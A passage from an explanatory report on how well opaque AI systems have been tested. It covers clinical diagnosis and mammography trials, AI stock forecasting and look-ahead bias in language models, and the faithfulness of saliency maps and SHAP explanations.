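At triage, the model's list was right for 51 of the 76 patients, and the two physicians' lists were right for 42 and 38. At admission, the model was right for only two more patients than the better physician, and Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. The figures are also less exact than they look, because the graders initially gave the same score only 54% of the time.

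Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That is fair for second opinions on a written record. But the two physicians had not treated these patients, and neither they nor the model could examine anyone or ask questions. They all depended on what other professionals had noticed and written down, including the nurse's presumptive diagnosis at triage and, later, the emergency doctor's thinking. The sample also left out patients the hospital sent home, so it could not show how often the model would have raised a false alarm about a patient with nothing serious.

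Diagnosis is also only part of emergency work. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs immediate treatment and who needs a bed. Peter Brodeur warned in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. The paper itself calls for trials in real patient care.

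### Newer models and patients in clinics

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December 2024, and had replaced both by the time *Science* published the results, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do as well or better.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro model, with real patients at the same hospital between April and November 2025. Before their urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic, 100 adults had a text conversation with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and then suggested diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had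 to.

Eight weeks after the appointments, researchers looked up the final diagnoses. AMIE's list had included the right one for 90% of patients, and its top three had included it for 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source of each answer rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective.

However, the clinic's staff received the transcript with AMIE's suggested diagnoses before each appointment, so their judgements were not independent of AMIE's. Seeing the transcript and suggestions may have improved their own lists or influenced the final diagnosis in the chart. Staff could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. The study had no group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE, so it could not show whether the conversation improved anyone's care. The researchers also excluded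 emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The results suggest that such conversations are feasible under close supervision, but 100 patients are too few to rule out a rare, serious mistake.

Better treatment decisions do not necessarily improve patients' health, at least in the short run. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a 2025 Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients, in which clinicians with an LLM's help made sounder treatment plans. However, epocrates, a medical information service, reported that treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

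### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve care comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all the women are healthy. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over part of this work. The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A computer randomly assigned each woman to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support.

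In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to look at the image before turning the marks on. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests. Each of the 16 radiologists rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

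| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found was statistically significant.

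Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so treating them with surgery or radiotherapy has no benefit. Doctors call the detection of such tumours overdiagnosis. For this reason, MASAI's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers have usually caused symptoms, so they are unlikely to be harmless. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and are more often fatal. If software finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings.

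In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more dangerous types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

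The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in one and 355 in the other. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers. The rest must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, or cancers that would never have been discovered. Finding the first kind earlier may benefit a woman, but finding the second kind can only harm her. Both count as successes in the formula for sensitivity.

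The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive (they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue), and the number of lowest-grade non-invasive cancers did not increase. The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) interprets this pattern as suggesting a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems likely for many of the extra cancers, but the largest increase among the invasive ones was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if doctors did find the extra cancers early, they should find fewer in the same group later.

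*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that none of MASAI's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Screening is meant to prevent these deaths, but they are rare and may come many years after a scan, so even a trial of this size would need much longer to detect a difference.

### Colonoscopy and diabetic eye screening

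During a colonoscopy, software can watch the video and highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancer. Sánchez describes two randomised trials. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Much of the gain in the smaller trial came from growths under 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer, so the benefit to patients is plausible but unproven.

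In these trials a doctor still decided what to do about each finding. A system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, gives its result without a specialist checking the images. Sánchez also describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which this system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity and met the targets set for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. At those rates, if 100 in every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 people without it to a specialist.

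The trial did not compare the system with eye doctors, so it does not show that the system outperforms them. Many patients might otherwise get no eye examination at all, and a system can be useful to them without matching a specialist. But no expert looks at the image before the patient gets the result, so patients depend much more on the trial's accuracy figures than they do when a radiologist makes the final decision.

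### What a trial can establish about an opaque system

Transpara is opaque because its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, does not share the source code and because the software relies on a neural network. The MASAI researchers could measure its effect without understanding how it works because they assigned women to groups at random. The groups differed only by chance in age, health and other characteristics, so the researchers could attribute the extra cancers found to the new way of reading. Fully understanding the software could not have replaced the trial, since even a program that people understand completely might distract radiologists or make them careless.

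A trial supports only claims about conditions like those in which it took place. MASAI used one maker's mammography machines in one part of Sweden, where radiologists recall few women by international standards. Because people don't know which features of an image the software relies on, they can't use those features to work out whether it would be less accurate with another machine or population, so they have to test it again.

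Researchers have done some of that external validation, which means testing on data from other places or periods. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the version of Transpara from the Swedish trial on 117,709 old examinations from Norway, made with a different manufacturer's machines. It was good at distinguishing examinations in which radiologists had found cancer at screening from the others, with an AUC of 0.949. This suggests that the scores are also useful outside Sweden, though it cannot show how Norwegian radiologists would have used them.

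Larsen and colleagues also ran a newer version, which became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the final MASAI results. It did better overall, with an AUC of 0.976, and gave the top score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But eleven of those cancers lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had originally rated as at least moderately suspicious. Under the Swedish procedure, a lower score would have meant one reader instead of two.

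Among 200 interval cancers, the old version gave its top score to 90 and the new one to 89, but only 66 cancers got the top score from both. A hospital that compared only the totals would miss this difference. Of 3,071 healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake, the old version gave the top score to 774 and the new one to 963. This might lead to more false alarms, depending on how radiologists reacted. The new version is probably better, but the MASAI trial tested different software, so it is not proof of how the new version performs.

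The way doctors used the software also mattered. The Swedish radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them automatically would have caused many more false alarms, so the trial does not support removing the radiologist. Hernström and colleagues also cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that fitted AI into the reading process differently and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. Those studies also used different software, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the procedure.

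Even within MASAI, it is unclear from the design what produced the gain. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the marks showed them where to look, or because a high score made them look harder. They may also have improved with practice. The increase was about 20% in the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger final figure may reflect radiologists' growing familiarity with the software and trust in it. The difference could also be due to chance. A hospital that kept the scores but dropped the marks could not tell from the trial whether it would lose most of the benefit.

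In ScreenTrustMRI, a newer Swedish trial, software picked out women at high risk whose mammograms had looked clear. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who then had an extra MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. The software had selected the women in both groups, so the comparison shows the value of MRI for those women, but not whether the software selects them better than a simpler method based on age and breast density would.

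Trial results are also averages, so a radiologist who knows that the software helps overall still can't tell from a low score whether it is wrong about a particular scan. A trial that ends after one screening round can't show whether doctors' unaided skills decline over years of using the software.

England is now running a much larger trial, called EDITH. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment had begun and that nearly 700,000 women would be invited. The trial will last three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If a supplier updates its software in that time, the researchers will have to either keep using an outdated version or combine results from versions that may flag different women.

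## Tests of automated stock analysis on past and live markets

Automated analysts have beaten human professionals in several tests on past data, narrowly when forecasting share prices and by a very wide margin in simulated portfolios. There is much less evidence from live markets. Stock picking is easier to score than cancer treatment because anyone can look up a share's price a year after a forecast, but nobody can rerun the market with different investors. Researchers mostly rely on the *back-test*, a test of a trading or forecasting method on past data. The people who design a back-test already know how the period turned out, and that knowledge can affect the result in several ways.

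### An AI analyst against human analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of a company's share price in twelve months. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Junbo Wang and Baozhong Yang built an "AI analyst" to make the same forecasts, and compared its forecasts with those of human analysts from 2001 to 2018. A 2022 draft of their study, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, explains how the AI analyst worked.

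Each time a human analyst issued a target price, the program made its own forecast for the same company, using public information up to the day before. The inputs included the company's past share prices and earnings, the state of its industry, interest rates, the oil price, and the tone of the company's regulatory filings. The researchers excluded the analysts' forecasts. They trained the program on cases from 2004 to 2006 for forecasts made in 2007, and moved the window forward by a year for 2008. If the market had fallen in one of the training years, they added earlier years so that the program also had examples from before the fall.

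A forecast made in December 2006 was for the price in December 2007, which nobody knew in January 2007. A strict test would exclude such cases from the most recent training year, but the draft does not mention doing so when it describes the training window.

The program won a round if its forecast was closer than the analyst's to the actual price. The researchers compared logarithms of prices so that the same percentage error counted equally for cheap and expensive shares. Suppose the analyst forecast $120, the program forecast $90, and the share ended the year at $100. The program would win because its error, |ln(90/100)| = 0.11, is smaller than the analyst's, |ln(120/100)| = 0.18.

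The team tried several methods before settling on a combination of three.

| Method | Share of analysts' forecasts it beat |
|---|---|
| Lasso (a weighted sum that drops unhelpful inputs) | 24.4% |
| Elastic net (a variant of lasso) | 27.2% |
| Support vector regression | 44.8% |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees, built in sequence) | 52.9% |
| Random forest | 53.4% |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences over time) | 53.5% |
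| Gradient boosting, random forest and LSTM combined | 55.9% |

Only the hard-to-interpret methods beat the analysts, and the most readable ones lost about three times out of four. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that simple models can usually match complex ones on noisy tabular data, although the team did not try the small, carefully optimised trees that Rudin recommends.

According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), the version of the study published in 2024 found that the combined program beat the analysts in 54.5% of forecasts. An earlier version, by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), reported 53.7% for year-end prices. The result is fairly stable, but the edge is modest.

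A count of wins also doesn't measure their size, so a program could win 109 rounds narrowly and lose 91 badly. The researchers partly addressed this with a simulated portfolio that bought shares where the program was more optimistic than the analysts and bet against the others. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine*, the team's own summary, gives the portfolio's abnormal return as 8.08% to 14.19% a year.

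Hindsight probably helped the program a little. The researchers wrote in the 2022 draft that they "kept training and improving the model until we were confident" it could beat analysts as a whole. Stopping at that point makes a team more likely to report a win, though the researchers limited this problem by choosing the three methods based on their errors on training data. They also took many of the company measures from a 2020 catalogue of patterns that academics had found in past returns, which an analyst in 2001 didn't have, even though the numbers themselves were available.

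Analysts have aims besides accuracy. An optimistic target price, for example, may please a company that does business with the analyst's employer. The researchers trained another model to predict each analyst's bias, and subtracted it. In the 2022 draft, this raised the analysts' share of wins from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 50%. In the published version, it raised their share only from 45.5% to 46.5%, closing about 22% of the gap. So it remains unclear how much of the program's lead came from handling information better and how much came from analysts' conflicts of interest.

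Human analysts did better on small and thinly traded companies, companies in financial distress, and companies whose value lies more in research or know-how than in buildings and machines. The program did better when there was a lot of public information to process. It had no real lead over the most consistent analysts. The roughly 7% of analysts who had been in the more accurate half in each of the previous five years won 49.9% of their rounds in the 2022 draft.

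The program's advantage over analysts tended to shrink over the study period. Analysts won 25.9% of rounds in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010. Cao and colleagues suspected that analysts were getting better data and software. When data such as satellite images of shops' car parks came on sale, analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the program, mainly at brokerages that had been hiring AI staff.

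Adding the analysts' forecasts to the program's inputs raised its share of wins against them to 57.8%. The combined model also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of those the program made alone. The analysts evidently had information that the other inputs lacked. But a model combined their forecasts with the other inputs, so the result doesn't show that analysts forecast better with an AI tool.

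### A simulated rival to fund managers

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh tested trades instead of forecasts. Their program adjusted the holdings of American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020. LeCompte writes in *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* that the program was a random forest, which the researchers retrained every year on 170 inputs, and that the test covered 3,337 funds.

Each simulated quarter, the program sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance and replaced weak holdings with similar shares that looked more promising. It sold especially poor holdings and put the money into an index fund. It had to keep each fund's risk and number of holdings about the same. After every quarter, the researchers reset each fund to its manager's actual holdings.

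In *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, Walsh (2025) reports that the managers had earned an average of $2.8 million of alpha a quarter, and that the program's changes added $17.1 million. The program did better than 93% of managers. DeHaan told Walsh that the result so surprised the team that they spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

Even if the calculation is right, managers might not have been able to earn that money. The simulation gave the program to one fund at a time, and Noh pointed out that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. DeHaan argued that a firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts. But Breiman did not publish the random forest until 2001, so for the first third of the period the simulation gave funds a tool that didn't exist yet.

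The program also changed about half its holdings every quarter and relied mostly on simple inputs such as company size and trading volume. If much of the gain came from small or thinly traded shares, a large fund would have had trouble earning it, because its own purchases would have pushed up their prices.

*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) predicted the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behaviour. Like the concordance studies of Watson, this measures only agreement, here with the managers, but it suggests that a machine could copy much of what they do, perhaps more cheaply.

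### Look-ahead bias in language models

Researchers can limit a random forest's training data to the years before each forecast, but usually not an LLM's, because the developer has already trained the LLM on a large part of the internet, including articles about what happened next.

In 2024 Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4 the financial statements of companies and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. They removed names and dates so that the model could not recall the answer. They reported that it was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for human analysts.

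Later research casts doubt on that safeguard. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) argue in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that masking leaves subtler cues in place. They cite a 2025 experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which masking failed to stop a model from recalling past economic figures. A model might also recognise a company from an unusual set of accounts, even without its name. This does not prove that GPT-4 recognised the companies in the Chicago study. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

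*Look-ahead bias* means inflated test results caused by a model having information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. A developer later trained a model on text that almost certainly included the announcement and the months of articles about the rise. If a researcher gives that model the original headline and asks whether it is good or bad for the share price, the model will probably answer "good". The researcher will count this as a correct forecast, although the model may only be reproducing what the later articles reported.

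To measure such recall, Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, a model from Meta with training data up to December 2023, only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". It had no headline to reason from, so a confident answer had to come from its training. The researchers read off the probability of each word and added two of them:

Lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

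For Kodak on July 29, 2020, P(up) was about 0.9999. The average propensity was about 0.88 for 2020 but fell to practically zero just after the training cutoff. Among 7,806 queries about dates in 2024, the highest propensity was below 0.0001.

The researchers checked the recalled directions against real returns, since a confident answer can still be wrong, and found that the directions predicted the returns. They then tested whether recall had inflated forecasts from headlines. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the model's rating of a headline, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return that was 0.21 percentage points higher. This association was about a third stronger where the propensity was one standard deviation higher.

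The researchers model a contaminated forecast as an honest forecast plus a leak:

Forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

Here L is how far the model has memorised the outcome, γ is how strongly memorisation affects its forecasts, and the surprise is the part of the return that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the news justified expecting a 2% rise, but the share rose by 12%, a surprise of 10 points. With L = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the forecast becomes 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 6%. The error falls from 10 points to 6 without any improvement in reasoning. For a date after the cutoff, L is zero and the forecast returns to 2%.

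The test can't completely separate memory from newsworthiness, because the model recalls most about heavily covered periods, when headlines may affect share prices more anyway. The extra predictive power disappeared in 2024, as the memory explanation implies, but the propensities for that year were all so close to zero that there was almost nothing to compare.

A cleaner test uses a model that was never trained on later text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected up to that year. They rated 2014 headlines with the 2013 model, 2015 headlines with the 2014 model, and so on, then rated all the headlines again with the 2024 model. A simulated portfolio that bought shares with good headlines and bet against those with bad ones had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 using the year-by-year ratings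 and 3.65 using the 2024 model's ratings.

Look-ahead bias therefore inflated the result, but most of the apparent skill remained without it, which is encouraging for forecasting from news. However, these models have 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading commercial models, which may have memorised much more.

Retraining a leading model for every past year would cost too much, so other researchers try to suppress what it has memorised. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) trains one small model on material the large model should forget and another on material it should keep, then uses the difference between them to adjust the large model's word probabilities. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) prompts the model to recall what happened, then subtracts that memory's influence from its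 trading decision. The study tested five models on five very large companies. In the most affected model, the correction reduced the average simulated return for 2010 to 2020 by 67.1%, while the larger models' results for 2025 hardly changed. Much of the original profit probably came from memory, though the subtraction may also have removed some real reasoning.

According to Li and colleagues, long back-tests of a language model are misleading, but the period since its training cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions.

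### A live test from April 2025

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, avoided look-ahead bias by collecting forecasts before the outcomes existed. From April 2025 to January 2026, they asked an unnamed leading American model to search the web each night and rate about 1,000 of the largest US companies from −5 to 5. They then simulated a portfolio that bought the 20 highest-rated shares when the market opened and held them until the next day's opening.

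The portfolio gained about 50%, while the Russell 1000, the index of all these companies, gained about 26%. After allowing for six known sources of risk, Chen and Pu report an alpha of 0.184% a day with a t-statistic of 2.46, which means that the estimate was 2.46 standard errors above zero. Over the 252 trading days in a typical year, this comes to:

0.184 × 252 = 46% a year

With daily compounding it would be 59%. Hardly any fund has earned that much for long.

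The paper's abstract and main text give 0.184%, but its regression tables give 0.334%, with a t-statistic of 2.96. Chen and Pu call the draft preliminary and keep updating their results, which may explain the difference.

Even on the lower figure, nine months is too short to establish much. The standard error is 0.184 / 2.46 = 0.075 points a day, or about 19 points a year, so the data are reasonably compatible with any alpha from 9% to 83% a year. A test this short can detect only very large effects, because an estimated alpha had to exceed about 38% a year to be two standard errors above zero. If the true alpha were 5% a year, which most fund managers would consider a very good result, an equally noisy portfolio would need about 36 years to reach that threshold.

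Luck is also a serious possibility. A worthless strategy has roughly one chance in 140 of producing a t-statistic this high. Many teams are testing language models on shares, and those that find nothing are less likely to publish. For similar reasons, Harvey and colleagues, whose 2016 work Chen and Pu cite, proposed that a newly discovered pattern should have a t-statistic above 3.

The alpha also depends on Chen and Pu's estimate that the portfolio moved only about 0.3% for each 1% move in the market, which looks too low for 20 large companies with a tilt towards growth stocks. Because the market was rising, a low estimate counts more of the gain as alpha. If the portfolio had moved one for one with the market, its alpha would be its lead over the index, only about 0.11% a day. The low estimate could come from a mismatch in timing, because the portfolio's returns ran from opening to opening,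 while the standard daily figures for market risk run from close to close. If Chen and Pu used those figures, the portfolio would have looked less tied to the market than it was.

The researchers found no ability to identify losers, as the lowest-rated shares did not do significantly worse than their exposure to risk would predict. They suggest that companies and social media users obscure bad news. But the estimated alphas of the lowest-rated portfolios were mostly between −0.1% and −0.2% a day, similar in size to the winners' positive alpha of 0.184%. A longer test might show that the model can identify both winners and losers, or neither.

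Trading costs look manageable for a small investor. The portfolio replaced 57% of its shares on an average day, and Chen and Pu estimate that the cost of this trading would consume less than a tenth of the alpha. A large fund's trades would also move prices against it.

Nobody can repeat the test, because the model searched the web as it stood each night and the researchers always used its newest version. The model's ratings also vary when someone asks the same question again. The main test used ratings from single queries, and in a check on 30 shares, such ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the average of many repeated queries. Which shares reached the top 20 therefore depended partly on chance.

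### The Watson-based fund and other AI-run funds

Years of trading with real money would be better evidence. The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF, an exchange-traded fund whose shares anyone can buy on the stock market, has traded since October 2017. The fund copies an index that Amplify ETFs, the company behind the fund, says runs on the IBM Watson platform and uses up to ten years of historical data as well as recent news. According to the fund profile *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*, the shares in the index depend on a proprietary model from the company EquBot. The fund's record therefore reflects EquBot's model more than the quiz system or the cancer program.

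Trackinsight lists the fund's returns up to March 11, 2026, apparently as totals for each period. ETF Database lists undated returns for the fund, apparently as yearly rates, beside the average for other funds in the same category.

| Period | Total return, Trackinsight | The same per year | Yearly return, ETF Database | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
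| 3 years | 62.0% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 years | 17.6% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

The fund trailed its category over one year but beat it over three and five. Neither source gives a return since launch, and the five-year annual return can double depending on the dates used. A lead of two points a year over five years could also be luck. If the fund's return typically differed from the category's by 8 points in a year, an ordinary figure assumed here for illustration, the standard error of the five-year average would be 8 / √5 = 3.6 points. The category average is also a weak benchmark, because an investor's alternative was probably a cheap index fund. The Watson-based fund charges 0.75% a year. It held $111 million at the end of October 2026, according to ETF Central, a small amount for a nine-year-old fund.

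The performance of AI-run funds as a group is even harder to judge, because outsiders seldom know which funds are run by AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), a set of research slides, estimates hedge funds' use of ChatGPT from changes in their holdings, because it cannot be observed directly. If public financial data explain 20% of the changes in a fund's holdings, and adding ChatGPT's ratings raises this to 26%, the fund's "reliance" on AI is 6 percentage points. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2026) similarly measures how closely mutual funds' trades follow the signals of a neural network.

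A fund could score highly on either measure because its managers reached the same conclusions without AI. A list of funds that advertise AI would be no better, because it would miss funds that keep their methods secret. It would also consist mostly of funds that survived, unless someone had recorded the ones that closed.

### Lasting skill, luck and vanished patterns

Opacity causes more trouble for an investor than for a radiologist, because a good record goes out of date faster in markets. A tumour doesn't change its appearance when software learns to find it, but a pattern in share prices often disappears once enough traders discover it, because they buy the cheap shares until they are no longer cheap. Chen and Pu cite research showing that returns from known patterns shrink after academics publish them, and that most daily patterns were no longer profitable by the early 2000s. Investors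 therefore need some way to judge whether a good record will continue.

Suppose two funds have identical records. One buys shares that are about to join a major index, because index funds will soon have to buy them. The other follows a neural network that nobody can interpret. Both then lose money for three years. Investors in the first fund can check whether index funds still buy on the same schedule and whether rivals have started buying earlier, while investors in the second can look only at its returns.

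Returns are slow to settle the question. A fund with a steady Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 19% chance of doing worse than safe government bills over three years through bad luck alone, if returns follow a normal distribution. If its skill has vanished, the chance is 50%. An investor who started out thinking that these two cases were equally likely would calculate, after three bad years:

Probability that the skill has vanished = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.19) = 72%

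So there would still be more than a one-in-four chance that selling meant abandoning a good fund.

The problem is smaller for strategies that make many independent bets each day. If such a strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 3, its average gain would be two standard errors above zero in about five months, so an investor could learn a good deal from the record alone. But the investor could not tell from it what market change might end the gains.

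Knowing which inputs a program uses is often not enough to tell whether its returns will last. DeHaan and his colleagues found that their program relied mostly on company size and trading volume. Its returns might have been a reward for holding shares that are hard to sell, which could last for decades, or they might equally have come from mistakes that other traders have since learned to avoid.

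A stated reason can also be wrong, since people easily invent explanations for patterns they have already found. But unlike a track record alone, a reason can be tested on other evidence. If the model in the live test failed to spot losing stocks because companies disguise bad news, it should do better when the news is hard to disguise, as with a missed debt payment. A language model can produce a reason for every rating it gives, but that helps an investor only if the reason reflects how the model reached the rating.

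## Whether explanations show how a model reached its output

The explanations that accompany opaque models are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Researchers seldom know the true explanation to compare them with, so they change something that should matter, such as the model's weights or a sentence in the question, and check whether the explanation changes too.

### Heat maps on medical images

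The simplest heat maps use gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel would raise a pneumonia score from 0.830 to 0.832, that pixel gets a stronger colour than one that wouldn't change the score. GradCAM, a popular alternative, uses the coarse grid of features in the network's last layers, so its maps show soft patches rather than speckles.

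In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a faithful map should change a great deal. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the mapping methods fully passed both checks. With most methods, a picture of a handwritten zero produced much the same map whether the network had been trained on correct or shuffled labels. These maps may largely trace the edges in a picture, which stand out whatever the network has learned.

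*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the randomisation test to eight saliency-map methods on chest X-rays. One network detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and another detected pneumonia. The researchers randomised each network's weights layer by layer and measured how closely the map still resembled the original. A method passed if the final map differed from the original at least as much as maps of two different X-rays usually differ. Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. GradCAM was one of three that passed both.

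The team also measured how well each map located the disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What marked the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Usual position of the disease in earlier patients | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The "usual position" map was the same for every patient, yet it located disease at least as well as most of the heat maps. XRAI did better but failed the randomisation test in both tasks. XRAI divides an image into regions before colouring them, so much of the map's shape may come from the X-ray itself.

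A faithful map can still get a poor location score. If a network recognises pneumonia from a metal marker in the corner of the film, a faithful map will highlight the marker and not the lung. The randomisation test avoids this problem, but its results depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these images. In the X-ray tests, some methods failed for collapsed lungs but passed for pneumonia. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and such a map could still leave out half of what the network used.

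Clinicians often like explanations of this type, but Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026) found the explanations' effect on decisions much less clear.

### Shapley values and a loan application

The best-known method for explaining predictions from tables of data is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP applies this rule to divide the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction among the facts about that applicant.

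Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of default when it has no information about an applicant. The estimate rises to 16% with a low income, 20% with a missed payment, and 40% with both. The method has to divide the 30 extra percentage points between the two facts. The effect of each fact depends on which is added first, so the method calculates the effects in both orders and averages them.

| Order | Points for low income | Points for missed payment |
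|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 40 − 16 = 24 |
| Missed payment first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 13 | 17 |

The general formula for fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and f(S) is the prediction based only on the facts in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*. With two facts it is always 1/2, as in the table.

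Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the points has all three of these properties: the points add up to the prediction, an absent fact gets none, and a fact whose effect grows when the model changes doesn't lose any. These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the result describes how the model works.

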